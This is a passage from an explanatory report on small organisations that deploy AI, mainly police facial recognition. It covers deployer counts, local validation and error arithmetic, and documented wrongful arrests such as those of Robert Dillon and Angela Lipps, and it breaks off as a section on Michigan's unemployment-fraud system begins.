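# Governing small AI deployers: local agencies, clinics and small firms

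## Who builds AI systems, who deploys them, and who can test them

A deployer is an organisation that uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system in its own work or decisions. Most deployers had no part in building the systems they use. Police departments buy software that matches faces, hospitals buy models that predict which patients will get worse, and small firms subscribe to chatbots that draft letters and contracts. Small deployers, such as a nine-officer police department or a rural hospital without a data scientist, are those with few staff and little money or expertise for testing these products. When a product makes an error, the harm usually falls on someone other than the deployer's staff, such as a suspect, a patient or a benefit claimant.

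US state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). AI laws do not all bind the same people. Some laws and bills address frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Statutes usually define these companies by their revenue and the computing power used in training. Others address organisations that use AI for consequential decisions, those that greatly affect a person's job, home, benefits, credit or medical care. Neither kind clearly helps someone whom a small-town police force wrongly matches to a photograph.

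### From developer to the person affected

Curl and Rozenshtein sort the actors in AI into seven roles: chip designers and manufacturers, cloud computing providers, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, platforms that support the rest, and end users. Chips and cloud computing serve every kind of AI, but the later roles are easier to see in a single product, such as a face-matching tool that a company sells to a town's police.

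A developer collects many face images and uses them to train an algorithm that scores how alike two faces are. A vendor turns the algorithm into a product for detectives, with a search page, user accounts, and either a database of photographs or a link to booking photographs that the police already hold. The vendor may have built the algorithm or may license it from someone else, so the company that sells the product may not be the developer.

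The police department is the deployer. One of its detectives uploads a still from a shop's camera (the probe image), and the software runs a one-to-many search, which compares that face with every face in the database and returns the most similar ones. The detective reviews the list, chooses one candidate or none, and decides how much more evidence to look for before seeking an arrest. The last party is the person in the chosen photograph, who had no say in the purchase and may never learn that a search took place. A match to the wrong person is a false positive.

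One company can fill several of these roles. Clearview AI is both a data supplier and a vendor. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, it built its database by scraping billions of images from sites such as Facebook, and US police had run nearly a million searches with its product by 2023. National governments sometimes play a role too. Britain's Police National Database uses face recognition software from Cognitec, and the Home Office, the interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (2025) to test the software. A small British force that searches the database is therefore using software that a national laboratory has tested, while a US town that buys directly from a vendor may have no such body to test what it buys.

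The meaning of "deployer" varies. Curl and Rozenshtein count Google as an application deployer because it offers the chatbot Gemini, so their category is broader than organisations that use AI in their own work.

The knowledge needed for a test is also split among the developer, the vendor and the police. The developer has the algorithm and the training images, and the vendor knows how the product sets its thresholds. Only the police know what their camera stills look like and how their cases turned out.

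### How many deployers there are

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of US firms that produce frontier systems at five to ten. Far more organisations might deploy AI, including the 91,438 local governments that *Government Organization Summary Report* (Silva and Wintemute, 2026) counted in 2025. Of these, 38,704 were counties, municipalities and townships, which provide general services such as policing; the rest were school districts and special districts for things like water or fire protection. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Latest City and Town Population Estimates of the Decade* (2020), about 76% of some 19,500 incorporated places had fewer than 5,000 people in 2019, and almost 42% of those small places had fewer than 500.

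Police forces follow the same pattern. *Census of State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies, 2018* (Gardner and Scott, 2022) reports 17,541 agencies, of which 40% had fewer than ten full-time-equivalent officers and 69% had 24 or fewer. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, the federal office that runs this census, describes the small-town department with ten or fewer officers as the most common type of agency. But the 7% of agencies with 100 or more officers employed 64% of all full-time officers, and the 80 largest alone employed 29%.

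The American Hospital Association's *Fast Facts on U.S. Hospitals, 2026* (2026) lists 6,100 hospitals for fiscal 2024, including 5,121 community hospitals. Of the community hospitals, 1,805 were rural and 1,554 were independent of any system. Independence may matter more than location here, because a rural hospital in a large system can in principle use the system's analysts. The figures do not show how many hospitals are both rural and independent.

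All of these are counts of possible deployers, and they leave open how many of the organisations use AI. For businesses there is a direct measure, the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes out every two weeks. The latest reading puts AI use at 25.0% of US establishments, as Lichtenberg reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), with slowing growth among those with fewer than ten employees. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, worked out the averages by firm size over the six surveys to October 4, 2026:

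| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, size now makes almost no difference to how likely a firm is to use AI. This is a change since the spring, when the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that fewer than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees used AI, and that use had not grown significantly among firms with fewer than 20 employees.

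The survey has two weaknesses. The first is that its wording keeps changing. Since November 2025 it has asked about AI in any business function, where it used to ask only about producing goods or services, and on October 19, 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" to comply with an executive order. The 25.0% figure probably reflects the newest wording, but the table does not. The second weakness is more serious: "any business function" covers both a florist who drafts advertisements with a chatbot and a landlord who screens tenants with a score. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a supplement to the same survey, found that 57% of firms using AI did so in three or fewer functions. It also found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. As with the police,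 most deployers are small organisations, but large ones make up a much greater share when the count is of people.

### What testing involves

The cheapest test for a deployer is one that somebody else has already run, because the deployer then needs only someone who can read the result. A vendor benchmark, for example, is a score on a fixed set of cases with known answers. A developer producing one for face matching needs a large set of photographs with confirmed identities, engineers, and the algorithm itself, all of which it already has.

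The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, runs an outside benchmark for face recognition. Anyone may submit an algorithm, and NIST had tested nearly 200 by the time ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, published *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020). ITIF stressed that the most accurate algorithms were highly accurate across all demographic groups, but acknowledged that many of the others showed some bias. Because the algorithms differ so much, a police chief learns very little from hearing that NIST tested a product without knowing the name and version of the algorithm inside it. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2024) adds that submission is voluntary and that the results come from a laboratory, so NIST cannot say how the systems in use around the country perform.

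Some headline scores leave out the errors that matter most. The ACLU of Missouri, a state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, objects to laws that would approve any police face recognition system with a high enough score, such as a true positive rate above 98%. That rate is the share of searches that return the right person, among searches for people whose photographs are in the database. A search that returns twenty faces counts as a success if one of them is right. The rate excludes searches for people who are not in the database, where every face returned is someone else's.

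Even an honestly reported average error rate may not hold in a particular town, because the town's cases differ from the benchmark's. Suppose a tool fails on 1% of clear, front-facing photographs and on 20% of blurred camera stills. On a benchmark where 95% of the images are clear, it fails about 2% of the time. The same software fails about 16% of the time for a detective who works from stills in four cases out of five. These numbers are invented, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes accuracy on surveillance images as much lower and harder to measure.

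The number of false matches also depends on the size of the database. If *f* is the chance that photographs of two different people score above the threshold for a match, and *N* is the number of photographs in the database, a search for someone who is not in the database returns *N* × *f* wrong people on average. When *f* is one in a million, a county database of 50,000 photographs produces about one false match in every twenty such searches, and a state database of 10 million produces about ten in every search. A town that switches from the county database to the state one without changing the threshold should therefore expect about 200 times as many false matches from these searches.

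The remedy for this is local validation, which means testing the system on the deployer's own data and cases, before or during use. In the town, someone would pull old cases in which fingerprints or other strong evidence later established the person's identity, run the images through the tool at the setting detectives will use, and count the misses and false positives. They would also run images of people with no photograph in the database, to see whom the tool returns. This work requires case files with reliable outcomes, an analyst who knows some statistics, and the vendor's cooperation, since the analyst has to run searches in bulk and see the similarity scores.

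The National Physical Laboratory's test of Cognitec's software is a British example of a well-equipped test. It followed two international standards and used a set of images that the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, holds for the purpose. The set dates from 2022 and was first used to test NEC's NeoFace. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) then used it again to test Corsight's Apollo 4, which matches faces from live video. The expense of building a test set makes sense for a country that uses it three times, but would be absurd for a town. A stored set of images is still a kind of benchmark, so a force that relies on it does not yet know how the tool performs on the force's own stills.

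Small deployers are short of test cases as well as money. If a department tests a system on 30 usable old cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 10% (at the usual 95% confidence level). Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases in a row without an error. A big city may have that many on file, but a nine-officer department may not collect them in a decade unless it pools cases with its neighbours.

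Subgroup checks make this harder because they repeat the count separately for women and men, age bands and racial groups. The analyst therefore needs enough cases in every group and a reliable record of who belongs to which. Skipping these checks is risky. The Federation of American Scientists reports that errors seem to be much more frequent for some groups in uncontrolled settings, and the Commission on Civil Rights warns that even the best algorithms are likely to produce false positives for certain groups. Both findings are compatible with ITIF's point about the most accurate algorithms, which can do well on every group in a laboratory and still do worse on some when the images are poor.

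Monitoring after launch is a form of testing that continues for as long as the system is in use. Staff log each search and its outcome, look into complaints, and repeat the validation when the vendor updates the algorithm or the database grows. To do this, they need access to the logs, notice of each update, and reports of failures. They may not learn of failures unless someone tells them. If prosecutors drop a case because of a false positive and nobody tells the department why, the error never enters its records. The National Academies' *Strategies for Integrating AI into State and Local Government Decision Making* (2025) lists, among the questions an agency should ask, whether it has the maintenance structure and workforce to manage a system after deployment. It also notes that off-the-shelf tools that meet the specific needs of state and local agencies often do not exist yet, which makes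 a poor fit between product and site more likely.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Worry about small deployers tends to run together three claims that could easily come apart.

A list of bad cases cannot by itself establish that the harms of AI concentrate among small deployers, because it doesn't show how often errors occur. Since 69% of police agencies have 24 or fewer officers, small agencies would make most of the wrongful arrests if every agency were equally likely to make one. If wrongful arrests were instead proportional to the number of officers, large departments would make most of them. The fair comparison is errors per search or per decision, which requires records that few agencies publish. Publicity also skews the list, probably towards places with more reporters and civil-rights lawyers.

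Another claim is that deployers do harm because they lack the capacity to test. A case supports this claim only if a feasible test would have caught the error and the deployer could not have run it. An agency that had analysts and ignored them counts against the claim. So does an officer who arrests someone based on a match alone, since a more accurate tool would make mistaken arrests rarer but the practice would still be unsound.

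The remaining claim, that rules on frontier developers miss these harms, may be true for some products but not others. A face-matching algorithm is a narrow system that need not involve a frontier model, but the chatbot in a two-lawyer office may well run on one.

This last claim reflects a dispute over what the law should regulate. Some people would regulate models, such as those trained with more than a set amount of computation, and others would regulate uses, whoever built the software. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies, imposing duties on developers that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing. Their proposal excludes narrow systems such as face recognition.

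## Wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches

Wrongful arrests produce warrants, jail records and often lawsuits, so the harm from police facial recognition is better documented than the harm from most uses of AI. By June 2026 police in the United States had wrongfully arrested at least 15 people after false matches, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). At least two more cases have become public since. The police forces involved range from small-city departments with fewer than 100 officers to New York's, with more than 30,000.

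### From a camera still to an arrest warrant

In a one-to-many search, the software locates the face in the probe image, may resize or sharpen it, and converts it into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face. The database holds a template for each photograph, typically a booking photograph or driver's licence picture. The software compares the probe's template with every stored one and ranks the photographs by similarity score. The operator sees the top of this ranking, which may be a handful of faces or several hundred. Robert Dillon, a Florida man suing over his arrest, describes these steps in his *First Amended Complaint* (2026), and adds that the right person may appear far down the list or not at all. Unless someone has set a minimum score, the software returns the most similar faces it has, even if the culprit is not in the database.

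An analyst or detective then chooses a candidate. In many of the known cases, police next arranged a photo line-up, in which a witness looks at the candidate's picture among pictures of other people, called fillers. If the witness chooses the candidate, the detective swears to the evidence in an affidavit and asks a judge for an arrest warrant. The judge should sign only if the affidavit establishes probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe this person committed the crime. The judge normally sees only what the detective puts in the affidavit, so an omission is hard for anyone else to catch.

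### What a "93% match" means

In Dillon's case, a sergeant reported a "93% match on facial features". The figure measures how similar two templates are on a scale the software's developer chose, not the probability that they come from the same person. Other products score similarity from zero to 1,000.

The weight a score of 93 deserves depends partly on the size of the database, since a larger one produces more false matches. Suppose again that one stranger in a million would score that high. Suppose also that the culprit is in the database in 600 of every 1,000 searches, and always scores that high when present. Over 1,000 searches, a county database of 50,000 photographs would return about 50 strangers and 600 culprits with that score, so a candidate with a 93 would be the right person about 92% of the time. FACES, a system that the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs for police across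 Florida, held over 38.5 million images in 2022. A database of that size would return about 38,500 strangers and the same 600 culprits, so the candidate would be the right person less than 2% of the time. These rates are invented, but an officer who is told only "93% match" cannot tell which of the two cases applies.

Detectives often care less about everyone above a given score than about the face at the top of the list. Take a department that runs 1,000 searches, with the culprit in the database in 600 of them, and suppose the software ranks him first in 570 of those 600:

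| | Searches | Top candidate is the culprit | Top candidate is innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culprit in the database | 600 | 570 | 30 |
| Culprit not in the database | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| All searches | 1,000 | 570 | 430 |

Suppose police run 1,000 searches, the culprit is in the database in 600 of them, and the software ranks him first in 570 of those. The vendor could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, yet 430 of the top candidates, or 43%, would be innocent. A perfect algorithm would correct only 30 of these errors, because in the other 400 searches the culprit isn't in the database. More generally, if *p* is the share of searches in which the culprit is in the database and *r* is the rate at which the software then ranks him first, the share of innocent top candidates is 1 − *pr*. If the culprit were in the database in only 30% of searches, more than 70% of top candidates would be innocent,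 even at the advertised 95% accuracy.

A minimum score helps more, since it allows the software to return nobody. If it removed nine in ten of the innocent top candidates and one in ten of the correct ones, 513 culprits and 43 innocent people would remain, and the innocent share would fall to about 8%. However, the search would miss 57 culprits because of the minimum, and a detective with no other lead may not want to accept that.

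Real searches may do worse than the example. Detroit's former police chief, James Craig, once estimated that the software by itself would misidentify people 96% of the time. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested, quotes the remark in his *First Amended Complaint* (2023). Craig was guessing, and his figure is weak evidence about any particular algorithm, because even very good software could fail that often if the camera stills were poor or the database lacked most culprits.

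The top-ranked algorithms in NIST's latest benchmarks have very small gaps between demographic groups, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. NIST can measure how often an algorithm returns a stranger when the right person is absent, but it can't know what share of a town's suspects are absent from the database the town searches. Those absent suspects account for 400 of the 430 errors above. The rankings also don't measure errors by the person who picks a face from the list. Dillon's lawyers put the average error rate of professional facial examiners on simulated searches at about 30%.

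### Why a line-up can repeat the error

A line-up should provide a second, independent piece of evidence. An innocent suspect whom police found through a tip or a fingerprint has no particular reason to look like the culprit. Face search software, however, selects people for their resemblance to the culprit, perhaps from millions, so even an innocent suspect will probably look like him. Police then choose fillers who resemble the suspect, and these fillers are likely to look less like the culprit than the suspect does. A witness who picks the best likeness from the six photographs will therefore tend to pick the suspect.

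Suppose police in the example above put every top candidate in a line-up, and witnesses pick the culprit 80% of the time when he is there. They would identify 456 of the 570 guilty candidates. If innocent candidates looked no more like the culprit than the fillers did, witnesses might pick them 10% of the time. There would then be 43 mistaken identifications, and 91% of the people identified would be guilty. If witnesses picked innocent candidates 60% of the time because they resembled the culprit, there would be 258 mistaken identifications, and more than a third of the people identified would be innocent. In both cases, the detective's file would show a match and a witness who agrees with it.

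Yu and Wessler of the ACLU attribute at least seven of the first 14 known wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. In other cases, the only confirmation came from officers who compared the two faces themselves. This happened to Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother whom Maryland police wanted for bank fraud. An officer who already knows the software's result can make the same mistake as a witness at a line-up.

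### Three arrests

**Robert Dillon.** The police department in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, has fewer than 100 officers. The following account comes from Dillon's complaint and gives only his side of the lawsuit. Shortly before midnight on November 2, 2023, an officer answered a report that a man in a McDonald's had repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The next morning, another officer viewed the security footage and photographed the computer screen with his phone. In these pictures, the man's face is partly in shadow and turned from the camera. Dillon believes they became the probe image.

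The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent the images to neighbouring agencies. On December 15 a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which has well over 1,000 officers, emailed him the 93% match to Dillon. Dillon was a commercial crabber in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. O'Connell phoned him that afternoon, and Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose.

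The restaurant's manager had described the man as a regular customer, but Dillon lives 300 miles away. On January 10, 2024, she still picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was completely sure. She had been busy on the night and had not followed the encounter, and police never showed the girl any photographs. On January 12, an analyst checked licence plate readers and found no trace of Dillon's two vehicles in the county around the date of the crime. The file then has no entries for six months. When O'Connell applied for a warrant on July 31, he left out the plate search, the phone call and the manager's remark that the man was a regular. A judge signed the warrant the next day. A deputy arrested Dillon at home on August 26, and Dillon spent the night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges on October 24, 59 days after the arrest (the complaint gives 69, which does not match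 its own dates).

The man in the footage collected his food without ordering at the counter, so he had probably ordered through McDonald's app, and the order might have led to his name. Older footage of a regular customer might also have provided a clearer picture. According to Dillon, O'Connell did not ask the restaurant for the order or for older footage.

It is now uncertain which software made the match. In the original *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), filed on June 10, Dillon attributed the match to FACES and sued the Pinellas sheriff along with the other defendants. In the amended version of July 13, his lawyers dropped that sheriff and no longer named the system. Dillon also alleges that O'Connell never asked which algorithm the sergeant had used, how many candidates it returned, or whether the probe image was good enough.

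**Angela Lipps.** The police department in Fargo, North Dakota, has roughly 200 officers and no face recognition software of its own. In April and May 2025 a woman used a fake US Army ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in the area. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who had a similar case, ran the photograph from a fake ID through their own software and got a match to Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. They gave Fargo her name on request. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that his detectives had wrongly assumed West Fargo also searched with the surveillance images. The photograph on a fake ID need not show the person who carries it, so police could have identified the wrong culprit even if the software matched the face correctly.

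A detective compared the match with Lipps's driver's licence and social media photographs, according to Particle.news' *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months*. US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint on July 14 while she was babysitting four young children. Press accounts of her time in jail range from "more than five months" to six. The dates show 163 days, with 108 in Tennessee before she was booked in North Dakota on October 30 and 55 more before she was released on Christmas Eve. Kimberlee Williams had already spent six months in jail in 2021, although Lipps's lawyer, quoted by Biometric Update, believed Lipps's was the longest AI-related wrongful detention in US history.

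Nobody interviewed Lipps properly until December 19. Her lawyer then produced bank records that placed her more than 1,200 miles away at the time of the thefts, and prosecutors dismissed the charges. The detectives were not responsible for all of the delay. Lipps contested her extradition, according to FindLaw, a legal information site, and Fargo police maintain that nobody told them before December 5 that she was in custody. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she lost her home, car and dog while she was in jail. In her lawsuit, she alleges that her build, features and tattoos also differed from those of the woman in the footage, according to A&E. If so, a detective could have ruled her out by comparing the footage with a suitable picture of her.

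**Alain Vizcay Osorio.** The police department in Florence, Kentucky, also has fewer than 100 officers. On August 30, 2024, a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank there. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through face recognition software. It returned an old booking photograph of Osorio, a Nebraska resident, and the Facebook profile of a different man. These details come from a newsletter's summary of the case, Uniting Now's *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (2026). At least one of the two matches had to be wrong, which should have been a warning. Kilmer settled on Osorio, for reasons not given in the lawsuit, and police arrested Osorio later that year.

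Prosecutors dropped the case in 2025 after Osorio showed he had not been at the bank, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Like Dillon and Lipps, Osorio lived hundreds of miles from the crime, so the obvious thing to establish was where he had been that day.

### The same mistakes in large departments

Detroit's police force has about 2,500 officers and accounts for three of the known cases. Its officers arrested Michael Oliver in July 2019, although he had tattoo sleeves and the culprit did not. In January 2020 they arrested Robert Williams over watches stolen from a shop, after a search returned his driver's licence photograph and a witness picked him from a line-up. They held him for about 30 hours. In February 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a crime committed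 by a woman who was visibly not pregnant. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man they wanted, a difference officers could have noticed without technical expertise.

The table below starts from the list by Yu and Wessler, which had 14 names in spring 2026, and adds three later names. One is Jalil Richardson of North Carolina, who brings the ACLU's count to 15. The other two are Osorio and "Nick", a supermarket assistant manager whom Jacksonville deputies accused of trying to entice a 13-year-old girl online. Payne (2026) reported Nick's case in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. The size bands are approximate and refer to sworn officers in the agency that made the arrest or sought the warrant.

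| Officers | Agency | Person | Date of arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Jacksonville Beach, Florida | Robert Dillon | August 2024 |
| Under 100 | Florence, Kentucky | Alain Vizcay Osorio | 2024 |
| 100–499 | Woodbridge, New Jersey | Nijeer Parks | February 2019 |
| 100–499 | Maryland transit police | Alonzo Sawyer | March 2022 |
| 100–499 | Reno, Nevada | Jason Killinger | September 2023 |
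| 100–499 | Fargo, North Dakota | Angela Lipps | July 2025 |
| 500 or more | Detroit | Michael Oliver | July 2019 |
| 500 or more | Detroit | Robert Williams | January 2020 |
| 500 or more | Maryland county police | Kimberlee Williams | June 2021 |
| 500 or more | St. Louis | Christopher Gatlin | August 2021 |
| 500 or more | Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | Randal Quran Reid | November 2022 |
| 500 or more | Detroit | Porcha Woodruff | February 2023 |
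| 500 or more | Phoenix | Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | October 2024 |
| 500 or more | New York | Trevis Williams | April 2025 |
| 500 or more | Orlando, Florida | Beau Burgess | August 2025 |
| 500 or more | Jacksonville Sheriff's Office | Jalil Richardson | Charges dropped May 2026 |
| 500 or more | Jacksonville Sheriff's Office | "Nick" | Reported September 2026 |

Eleven of the 17 cases came from agencies with 500 or more officers, and two came from agencies with fewer than 100. These counts cannot show which size of department errs more often without the number of searches each agency runs.

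The true total is certainly higher than 17. Some defendants never learned that police had used face recognition on them, according to a Washington Post investigation cited by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Other cases become public years after the arrest. Police arrested Gatlin in August 2021 and his case became public in January 2025, while Kimberlee Williams's took almost five years. The count of 17 also excludes disputed cases, such as that of Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 over a $50 drug sale after a low-confidence match. Lynch maintained that the match was false but could not get enough information about the system to challenge it.

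Some details of the known cases are also unsettled. Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026) says Richardson spent more than 50 days in jail, but Dillon's lawyers say it was nearly three months.

### Software error and skipped police work

One-to-many searches routinely return innocent people. In his original complaint, Dillon said FACES ran more than 8,000 searches a month. If the 43% from the worked example applied, an innocent person would be the top match about 3,400 times a month. Florida police clearly do not arrest nearly that many people by mistake, so detectives must be discarding almost all of these leads after looking further, or never acting on them. In the known wrongful arrests, the detective acted on the false lead.

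Ordinary detective work would have cleared Dillon, Lipps and Osorio, which weakens the idea that these departments did harm because they could not test their software. Dillon's investigator ran one of the necessary checks, the plate search, but ignored the result. Jacksonville Beach might have learned from a validation study how often the top candidate is wrong when the probe is a phone picture of a screen, but the department's written order already described results as "strictly investigative leads".

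West Fargo's police department is smaller than Fargo's and had the same facial recognition match to the same woman, but its detectives decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anybody. This is the strongest counterexample to the view that wrongful arrests happen because departments are small.

The software still matters because it determines whom a careless detective will arrest. Yu and Wessler cite studies that found higher false match rates for people of colour, women, the young and the old, and most of the people in the known wrongful arrest cases are Black. A department that chose one of the better algorithms and set a sensible minimum match score would generate fewer innocent candidates, so how police buy these tools matters as well as how they use them.

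Small departments more often rely on searches that someone else ran. Jacksonville Beach took its match from the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, and Fargo took its match from West Fargo. Neither detective appears to have known basic facts about the search, such as which image was submitted or who else was returned as a possible match. Large forces can have the same problem. The search that led to Kimberlee Williams came from an unidentified member of Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. A bank investigator told police in Montgomery County, Maryland, that the name came from face recognition software, but told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her, so those officers could not have known that they were relying on software.

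The agencies involved mostly blame somebody else. Jacksonville Beach police said the State Attorney's Office alone decides whether to pursue a warrant. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would probably throw out an officer who offered him a face match as probable cause, though his own office arrested Richardson and "Nick". The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office said that results from FACES are never "matches", and that the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to treat one as probable cause.

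In Fargo, Zibolski first defended the arrest, arguing that detectives had relied on more than the software's result, the state's attorney had reviewed the case and a judge had approved the extradition, according to Particle.news. On March 24, 2026, he admitted mistakes and apologised for the damage to public trust. He did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still open.

Vendors take a similar position to Pinellas. According to the ACLU of Ohio, Clearview AI attaches a disclaimer to its search results about their reliability as identifications. The disclaimer is accurate, and it leaves the customer responsible for whatever is done with the results.

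Police argue, with some justification, that prosecutors and judges share the blame because both could have asked harder questions. But the case looks much stronger than it is to a judge who reads about a 93% match and a confident witness and isn't told that a license plate search found no trace of the suspect.

### Limits on arrests

Robert Williams settled his suit against Detroit in 2024 for $300,000, according to ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026), a legal blog. More importantly, the settlement bars Detroit police from requesting an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up. It also provides for training and an audit of older cases in which police used face recognition to obtain a warrant. Indiana law now places a similar limit on arrests, and a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill on the use of face matches in warrants.

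Such a rule would have stopped O'Connell, whose case against Dillon consisted of this combination. It fits Fargo less well, because detectives there had no line-up and added their own comparison of photographs to the match. If a rule mentions only line-ups, a detective might treat his own opinion of the likeness as the extra evidence. A safer rule would require at least one piece of evidence that does not depend on the suspect's appearance, such as a phone record, a fingerprint or proof that he was in the area.

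The last known Detroit case, Woodruff's arrest in February 2023, came before the settlement. This is mildly encouraging, but cases take so long to surface that it is too early to credit the new rules.

Other places restrict the technology itself. Dillon's lawyers count at least twenty jurisdictions that have banned police use of it, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont, and list Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts and Montana among the states with narrower limits. A ban prevents false matches from a department's own searches, but it also prevents correct ones. Depending on its wording, it may not cover a match supplied from outside the department, as in the Maryland bank case. It also does not protect residents from police forces elsewhere. Lipps had never been to North Dakota, and Reid was in Georgia when police there arrested him on a warrant from Louisiana, a state he had never visited.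 A limit on what can support a warrant also covers matches from outside the department, provided police disclose where the suspect's name came from.

Zibolski has temporarily banned Fargo's officers from using other police departments' face recognition, which leaves them with state and federal systems. He also promised training on how to submit images and interpret results. The ban would have prevented this mistake, but a detective could just as easily misread a result from a state system.

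### Courts, training and a policy that nobody enforced

The clearest judicial statement so far came on November 6, 2026, when US District Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against Kilmer. ID Tech, drawing on a Reuters report, quotes him as ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage. Qualified immunity shields officials from damages unless they violated a right already clearly established in law, and Kilmer had argued that Osorio could not show such a violation. Meredith saw good reason to think a judge would have refused the warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he settled on Osorio.

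A court considering a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's facts are true, so Kilmer may still win. The ruling also does not bind judges elsewhere. Still, it makes it harder for a detective to argue that face recognition is too new for the existing rules on probable cause to apply.

Courts can also throw out evidence. In Cleveland, police obtained a search warrant in a murder case without telling the judge that they had used face recognition, according to the ACLU of Ohio. The trial judge suppressed the evidence they found, and prosecutors appealed. Suppression gives police a reason to be candid in their affidavits but does little for someone like Lipps, who spent five months in jail without her case reaching trial.

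Florence already had a rule that should have protected Osorio. According to his complaint, the department's policy treats face recognition only as a source of leads, not as enough on its own to establish a suspect's identity. A Kentucky League of Cities (2025) policy document for police similarly states that a face search does not by itself establish probable cause. If Osorio's account is right, Kilmer went ahead despite the written rule, and nobody in the department stopped him.

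Such policies may still prevent wrongful arrests. When a policy leads a detective to drop a bad match, no lawsuit follows, so the success goes unseen. The Florence case suggests that a department needs someone other than the detective to confirm that he has followed the policy before he goes to a judge.

Jacksonville Beach's policy had a similar gap and was vaguer. Its order told officers to rely on the agency's "own identity determination" and not solely on the software. It did not explain what counted as a determination, so an officer could easily think a line-up was enough. Dillon alleges that no supervisor reviewed the match, the line-up or the warrant application, and that the department changed nothing after prosecutors dropped the case. The department promoted O'Connell to corporal about a month later.

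A small department could carry out this kind of review. A sergeant could refuse to forward a warrant application until the detective had recorded what image was searched, how many candidates came back, what evidence other than appearance supports the choice of suspect, and what evidence points against it. This might take a few hours a year in total, since a small city seeks only a handful of face-recognition warrants. It would be harder where the sergeant is also the investigator, but a prosecutor could ask the same questions there.

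A lawsuit in Reno, Nevada, may decide whether cities have a financial reason to prevent wrongful arrests. Reno police arrested Jason Killinger, a truck driver, in September 2023 after the Peppermill casino's face recognition system matched him to someone else. The ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, are supporting his case, according to Burt's *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (2026). Under US civil-rights law, a city owes damages for an officer's violation of someone's rights only if the plaintiff can trace the violation to the city's own policy or custom, or to a failure to train officers that amounts to deliberate indifference.

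Reno's liability now depends on the claim that it failed to train its officers, as the title of Burt's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (2026) indicates. Lipps similarly alleges that Fargo had no policy, training or oversight for face recognition at the time. If Killinger wins, a city could owe damages for failing to teach its officers to doubt a match, even when the software belongs to a casino.

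## Benefits and welfare-fraud systems in Michigan, Arkansas and Amsterdam

Between October 2013 and August 2015, software at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency flagged claimants for fraud, found them guilty and started collecting penalties, often without any employee opening the file. With a face match, by contrast, a detective still decides whether to seek an arrest. In 2016 Arkansas let software make the final decision on how many hours of home care a disabled person received. Both agencies served a whole state, and both systems used fixed rules. Amsterdam, which has fewer residents than either state, built a statistical model to identify doubtful welfare applications, tested it far more carefully than the states had tested their systems, and then dropped it.

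### How Michigan's system turned a mismatch into fraud

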